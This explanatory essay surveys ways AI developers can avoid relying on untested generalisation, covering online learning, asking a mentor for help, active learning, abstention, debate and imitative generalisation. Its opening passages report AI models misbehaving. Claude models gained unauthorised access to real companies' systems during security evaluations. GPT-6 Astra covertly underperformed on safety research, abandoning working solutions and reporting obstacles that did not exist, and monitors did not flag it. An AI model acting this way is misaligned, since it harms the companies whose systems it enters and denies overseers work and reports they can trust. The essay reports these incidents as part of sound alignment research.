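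OpenAI's own account of this unreleased model gives no failure rates from before or after the changes, so outsiders can't tell how much each one helped. The new evaluations may also have the weakness that Anthropic found in training near the test. OpenAI says that doing better on these evaluations led to safer behaviour in use, but those weeks may have included few new kinds of situation. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* (2026), praised the pause but warned that repeatedly fixing individual failures could leave the underlying problem in place.

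Anthropic has had failures in long tasks too. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems during security evaluations. According to the prompts, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but an error had left them connected. *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that the sessions involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It also planned an independent review by METR, which evaluates AI systems.

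In November 2026, OpenAI reported that staff had noticed its leading model, GPT-6 Astra, behaving differently on safety research, where it abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist (quoted in Mowshowitz, *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, 2026). OpenAI then gave the model matched coding tasks with different descriptions. It met about 10% of the hidden grading criteria on tasks described as safety research and about 16% on those described as improving AI capabilities. An OpenAI researcher said there was no evidence that this was strategic, and suggested that the model found the tasks suspicious but did not openly refuse. In most of the original sessions, the model's written reasoning contained no clear decision to do worse, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment.

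## Ways to rely less on untested transfer

OpenAI's staff built a test for GPT-6 Astra's poor work on safety research only after they noticed the problem while using the model. Developers can look for such problems routinely by collecting the inputs a system receives in use, finding the right answers and training on them. They then no longer have to assume that the system will handle those inputs correctly, but they learn about each kind of mistake only after the system has made it.

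### Training on inputs as they arrive

Christiano says in Arbital's *Online guarantees and AI control* that it is more or less impossible, in realistic settings, to rigorously use guarantees that assume the distribution of inputs stays the same. He prefers online guarantees, which limit the total shortfall over any sequence of inputs, as the mistake bound for the ten predictors does. When the inputs change, the system may do badly for a while, but it recovers as it learns the right answers.

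This suits work in which single errors are cheap. Christiano's post *Low stakes alignment* makes the condition precise. Let $\rho$ be the most that one decision can cost, and $k$ the number of decisions the system makes before developers can retrain it on the latest data. Over $T$ decisions, the system should lose no more than a constant times

$$\rho\,k\,\sqrt{T}$$

compared with a system that always does what people intend.

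A spam filter might cost its user a penny for each email it misfiles and be retrained every 100 emails. Ignoring the constant, the limit after 10,000 emails is $1\times100\times100$ pence, or a penny per email, which is no better than misfiling every email. After 100 million emails, the limit is a hundredth of a penny per email. But if one decision could bankrupt the user, $\rho$ is so large that, from the start, the limit exceeds everything at stake.

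The standard training method provably meets a limit like this only when the loss function is convex (bowl-shaped), which it isn't for neural networks. Christiano expects something similar to hold for them anyway, and says the experiments he knows of are consistent with it. He also warns that low-stakes decisions can add up to a disaster over thousands of small steps if people don't understand what the system is doing.

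An online guarantee also covers only the total score. Christiano imagines a predictor that forecasts some trivial detail much better than any person could. It earns a point each time it does so and loses a point whenever it gets an important forecast completely wrong. With 10,000 trivial forecasts and 50 important ones, it could fail all 50 and still match a person's total. He finds this behaviour unnatural and suggests ruling it out by requiring the predictor to do as well as simple modifications of itself, such as a team in which a person takes over the important forecasts, though he admits that this solution is unsatisfying.

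Picardi and colleagues point out that retraining may also invalidate the old safety case. Retraining also can't improve the ten-week predictions, because no one will ever supply the right answers for them.

### When one mistake is permanent

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study a learner whose mistakes can be irreparable. In each round $t$, its action has a probability $\mu_t$ of avoiding catastrophe, and its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product

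$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t$$

An agent that is 99.9% safe in each round has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 rounds safely. It can't learn by trial and error, so it may ask a mentor what to do.

Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, any algorithm either constantly asks the mentor for help or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. The exception is when the mentor's way of acting belongs to a class that an algorithm could learn online if mistakes were harmless. For such cases, they give an algorithm whose shortfall and share of rounds spent asking for help both approach zero as the number of rounds grows.

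*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) explains how much stricter this standard is. In ordinary online learning, 100 mistakes in 10,000 rounds is a success if the rate keeps falling. Under the stricter standard, the total has to shrink towards zero, even though it can only grow within a run. The agent achieves this by acting alone only in states close to ones it has already asked about, and asking for help everywhere else.

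The agent still relies on transfer, but only over short distances. It needs a measure of distance under which nearby states require similar actions, and such a measure can be hard to find. Two X-rays may differ only in a small white patch that changes the diagnosis. The agent also needs a mentor who knows the right action and can answer in time.

### Choosing which examples to label

Developers can look for ambiguous inputs before deployment. *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task* (Tamkin, Nguyen et al., 2022) describes a classifier trained on red squares and blue circles. The labels fit both a rule about colour and a rule about shape, so they don't determine how the classifier should label a blue square. A developer who notices this ambiguity could resolve it by getting a label for one blue square.

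Tamkin and colleagues let the model find such examples itself:

1. Fine-tune a pretrained model on a small labelled set.
2. Run it on a large pool of unlabelled examples and pick those where its most likely answer has the lowest probability.
3. Have people label these, add them to the training set, and train the original model again.

If a model gives a blue square a 55% chance of belonging with the red squares and classifies a red square with 98% confidence, it will select the blue square for labeling first.

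One of the datasets shows landbirds and waterbirds on land or water backgrounds. In training, 95% of the birds appear on the matching background, so a model that used only the background would get 95% right. In the test, only half of the birds appear on the matching background. The table compares the method with labelling the same number of randomly chosen examples.

| Task | Labels that random choice needs for the same accuracy | Accuracy gain in points |
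|---|---|---|
| **Landbird or waterbird** | 5 times as many | 11 |
| **Species in wildlife-camera pictures, new locations** | 1.8 times as many | 9 |
| **Whether a picture contains a person** | 1.6 times as many | 2 |
| **Stars given in Amazon reviews, new reviewers** | 1.3 times as many | 1 |

The procedure selected mismatched birds for labeling far more often than chance would predict, and the bird model's accuracy on them rose by 25 points. Without pretraining, the same procedure gave no benefit or made things worse. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that pretraining separates features such as bird and background, so that the model's predictions become uncertain when those features point to different answers. The method therefore reduces evidential dependence by increasing causal dependence. The developer can test inputs that would otherwise have gone untested, but relies on pretraining to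 find them.

Other experiments from the same period gave mixed results. *Plex* (2022) found that a related way of choosing examples reduced the number of labels needed by 20% to 30% when the model was pretrained, with the larger reduction after pretraining on the larger dataset. But in *Towards General and Efficient Active Learning* (2021), using a pretrained network to choose CIFAR-10 pictures mostly made an existing method worse. The pretrained network only chose the pictures, while a different network was trained on them from scratch, and pictures that reduce one network's uncertainty may do little to reduce another's.

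The pool also has to contain examples that break the usual pattern. One bird in twenty stood on the wrong background, so the model could query mismatched birds. If every camel in the pool stands in a desert, the model can't query one in a stable. A learner that generates its own queries avoids this limit but may produce strange and uninformative ones, according to Arbital's *Reliable prediction*, which suggests drawing queries from a realistic model of what people ask. A model that is confidently wrong, as the BERT models were about passive sentences, won't make a query at all.

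### Declining to answer

A system can also withhold its doubtful answers. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defines a learner that must either give an accurate answer or say "I don't know". Each time it declines, it then sees the right answer. With high probability it must make no mistakes, even if an opponent picks the questions, and it may decline only a limited number of times.

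One example is a bar with a troublemaker and a peacemaker among its regulars. A fight breaks out whenever the troublemaker is there without the peacemaker. With ten regulars, there are $10\times9=90$ possible pairs. The learner keeps a list of the pairs that fit everything it has seen. It predicts whether there will be a fight only if every pair on the list gives the same prediction, and otherwise declines to answer.

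Suppose Ann, Bob and Cat come in first. Some possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker imply a fight and others don't, so the learner declines to predict. A fight breaks out, so the troublemaker must be one of these three and the peacemaker one of the other seven, which leaves $3\times7=21$ pairs. The learner can now predict that Dan and Eve will drink in peace, although it has never seen them together, because all 21 pairs imply no fight. It declines at most 89 times, while a learner that memorised every group might have to see all 1,024.

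The prediction about Dan and Eve is transfer, but the learner can prove it correct if fights work this way. If two regulars start fights, all the remaining pairs can agree and be wrong. The ten predictors can also agree and be wrong if they share a flaw.

Avoiding every mistake can require a learner to decline to answer very often. Suppose the right answer is "yes" only when certain conditions, out of $n$ possible ones, all hold. A learner that guesses "no" when unsure makes at most $n+1$ mistakes. A learner that must never make a mistake can have to decline on the order of $2^{n/2}$ times. With 40 possible conditions, the first learner makes at most 41 mistakes, while the second can have to decline about a million times.

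*Reliable prediction* applies the idea to a hundred experts, much as Taylor's procedure works with ten predictors. But according to the essay, such guarantees are hard to prove for neural networks, or for anything else more complicated than a small set of experts or a class of linear predictors.

Developers therefore have to train language models to recognise their own limits, with no guarantee that the training will work. *KnowRL* (Kale and Dhami, 2025) cites recent research which found that even the best language models misjudge their own competence more than one time in five. The paper proposes a form of reinforcement learning to make these judgements more accurate. Whatever the method, developers can measure how well a model recognises its limits only on questions whose answers they know. They are relying on transfer again if they trust the model to decline the right questions among those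 nobody can answer.

### Breaking a judgement into smaller ones

Scalable oversight is meant to make hard answers checkable by splitting them into parts that people can judge. In debate, for instance, two AI systems argue over whether an answer is right until they reach a point that would decide it, and a person judges only that point. If each round halves the part in dispute, six rounds isolate one step out of 64.

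Bowkis and colleagues see two obstacles to using this on alignment research. First, some of the parts still need difficult judgement. Someone assessing whether a new model is safe has to decide how much they can learn about it from an experiment on a deliberately flawed small model, and experts may disagree. The existing proposals assume that one person can judge each part correctly. Splitting up the task still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but we don't yet know whether that holds for alignment research.

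Second, someone has to combine the judgments about the separate parts, and the errors in those judgments may be correlated. Suppose ten papers each support the claim that a model is honest, and each has a 10% chance of being misleading. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is one in ten billion. If all ten rely on the same assumption, which has a 5% chance of being false, and all would mislead if it were, the chance is at least 5%. A judge who assessed each paper's stated uncertainty perfectly but assumed the errors were independent could therefore underestimate the chance that all ten mislead by a factor of hundreds of millions.

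AI agents that do research may add to this problem, since copies of one model share weights and training data. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people can check. A second agent would try to predict the original conclusions from the condensed version alone, and its success would measure how much of the original research that version preserved. They propose this as future research and report no test of it.

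### A model that looks for another's contradictions

Christiano's alternative to trusting transfer from simple sentences to complex ones, in the Arbital essay *Learning and logic*, was to check a model's answers against each other. One model, $P$, gives each logical sentence a probability of being true. A second model, $A$, looks for places where those probabilities conflict. Training penalises $P$ for each conflict and rewards $A$ for finding it. There are four kinds of check:

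1. The probability of a sentence $\varphi$ must equal the probability of "$\varphi$ and $\psi$" plus that of "$\varphi$ and not $\psi$".
2. Adding a special case to a general statement must not change its probability.
3. Obviously equivalent sentences must have the same probability.
4. Facts that someone has observed must have a probability of 1.

Suppose $P$ assigns probability 0.6 to a program printing 1, 0.5 to it printing 1 and running for over an hour, and 0.3 to it printing 1 and running for an hour or less. The last two should sum to the first, but they sum to 0.8, so we know that at least one of the three is wrong without running the program. Such checks let us test part of $P$'s behaviour on sentences whose truth we can't determine.

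They can also find less direct conflicts. Suppose $P$ is confident that a property holds for 0, and that whenever it holds for one number it holds for the next, but doubts that it holds for 1,000,000. $A$ can ask about 500,000, then about the middle of whichever half contains the change, and after about 20 questions it has two neighbouring numbers for which $P$ gives different answers. Christiano calls this a happy coincidence and doesn't expect it to work for every valid kind of reasoning.

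If $P$ passed every possible check, its probabilities would provably describe some coherent set of possibilities that fit the observations. In practice, $P$'s probabilities will always contain contradictions, and $A$ will always find some. Training therefore makes $P$ consistent only on the kinds of sentence that $A$ tends to select, and nothing in the scheme makes $A$ select sentences that matter. For example, if $A$ only finds contradictions about prime numbers, the training doesn't help someone who wants to know whether a bridge design is sound.

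Christiano considered rewarding $A$ for questions that $P$ treats as related to the question of interest, training a third model to judge relevance, and favouring short sentences. He found no principled reason to expect any of these to work, and wrote that without a solution "the whole thing is useless". Letting people judge the contradictions would allow a wider range of questions, but a powerful $A$ would also earn rewards by misleading the judges.

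### Letting people choose the rule

In imitative generalisation, which Christiano proposed in 2020, people decide how to extend a pattern to new inputs. *Notes on Learning the Prior* explains the idea and recommends Beth Barnes's dog-breed example. Every husky in the labelled photographs is on snow, but some in the new photographs are on grass, and the people labelling the new photographs don't know what a husky looks like. A network could learn that a husky is a large, fluffy, wolf-like dog, or that a picture with a white lower half shows a husky. Both rules fit the labelled photographs, but only the first works for huskies on grass.

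The method has three steps:

1. Search for an explicit set of rules, $z$, that people find plausible and that helps them predict the known labels.
2. Give $z$ to people and have them label a random sample of the new photographs.
3. Train a network on these labels and use it on the rest of the new photographs.

The network in the last step only handles photographs from the same distribution as its training set, so developers can test it in the ordinary way. The step from snow to grass happens in the choice of $z$, which is the set of rules that maximises

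$$\log p(z)+\sum_i \log p(y_i\mid x_i,z)$$

Here $p(z)$ is how plausible people find the rules, and $p(y_i\mid x_i,z)$ is the probability they would give to the known label $y_i$ of photograph $x_i$ if the rules were true.

Suppose people find the wolf-like rule 100 times as plausible as the snow rule, and both rules give each known label a probability of 95%. The wolf-like rule then leads by 100 to 1. But if the snow rule gives each label 96%, perhaps because snow is easier to spot than the shape of a dog, it gains on the wolf-like rule with every labelled photograph. After 100 photographs, the wolf-like rule still leads by about 35 to 1. After 1,000, the snow rule leads by about 350 to 1. Human judgement decides between the rules only when they fit the known data almost equally well.

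The main difficulty is deciding what form $z$ should take. A few pages of text might be enough for dogs but couldn't hold everything a large network learns. If $z$ is more like a library, people have to consult it piece by piece with the help of other models, and they can't easily judge how plausible it is as a whole. By 2022, Geoffrey Irving thought $z$ would probably be the weights of a network, which people would then have to understand. Barnes said in a podcast interview that nobody had a version that seemed likely to work, although impractical versions would do roughly the right thing.

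Even a working version would rely on people generalising correctly. That seems safe for identifying dog breeds, because a dog's breed doesn't depend on whether it is standing on snow. People have much less experience judging how an AI system might behave in situations no system has been in.

### Wider training and limited release

A simpler approach is to train on more kinds of situations, so that fewer of the situations the system encounters in use are new. Developers can vary the decisions the system has to make, such as whether to obey an order to stop. They can also vary details that shouldn't matter, such as the wording or the available tools. For example, Anthropic added unused tools to its chat-based safety training.

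However, the number of possible situations quickly outgrows the number of training examples. If situations differ in ten ways with three possibilities each, there are 59,049 combinations, and 10,000 examples cover at most 17% of them. The system has to generalise to the rest. A developer can test whether it does by keeping whole kinds of situation out of training. If the system fails, the developer has to resist adding them to training, because they would then no longer test whether it generalises to something new, as happened with the blackmail scenarios for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

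Limited release tests the system in situations that nobody thought of. The developer gives the system to a few users, watches what it does, and turns each failure into a test, as OpenAI did with its long-running model. In Christiano's formula, restricting what the system can do lowers $\rho$, the harm from one bad decision, and pausing it quickly lowers $k$, the number of decisions before a correction.

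A trial with no failures gives limited reassurance. After 1,000 sessions without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. That would be 3,000 failures a day in a service with a million daily sessions. The calculation assumes that the first users resemble later ones and that the monitors notice every failure. It also assumes that the first failure would be tolerable, which Bowkis and colleagues reject for a system that could do serious harm.

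### Whether developers can avoid relying on transfer

In *What does it mean for correct operation to rely on transfer learning*, Taylor prefers designs that avoid transfer, and Christiano's essay on online guarantees gives a reason for this. Suppose developers train a system on questions they can answer, so that it will answer questions they can't. It might learn to give the right answer or the answer its developers would give, and these are the same for every training question. *Notes on Learning the Prior* adds that the developers' answer may be simpler to learn, because it involves only things that people can check. Developers can't test which one the system learned, because any data that could show the difference could also have been used to train the system to give the right answer.

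The argument for accepting some untested transfer is that all of these methods still depend on it, if only by assuming that nearby states call for similar actions or that people can judge the deciding point of a debate. A developer that avoided transfer altogether would have to make its AI system decline every question whose answer nobody can check, including many that people most want it to answer. That developer could also fall behind competitors that accepted some transfer.

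The two positions differ less than they seem to, because some of these assumptions are much easier to test than others. Developers can ask the mentor about pairs of nearby states and see how often the right actions differ. They can try imitative generalisation on dog breeds that they know but the labellers don't, and count how many huskies on grass the labellers recognise. Nobody has a comparable experiment for a model that answers ten-week questions after training only on short ones. Developers can only shorten both periods and hope that the result holds at full length.
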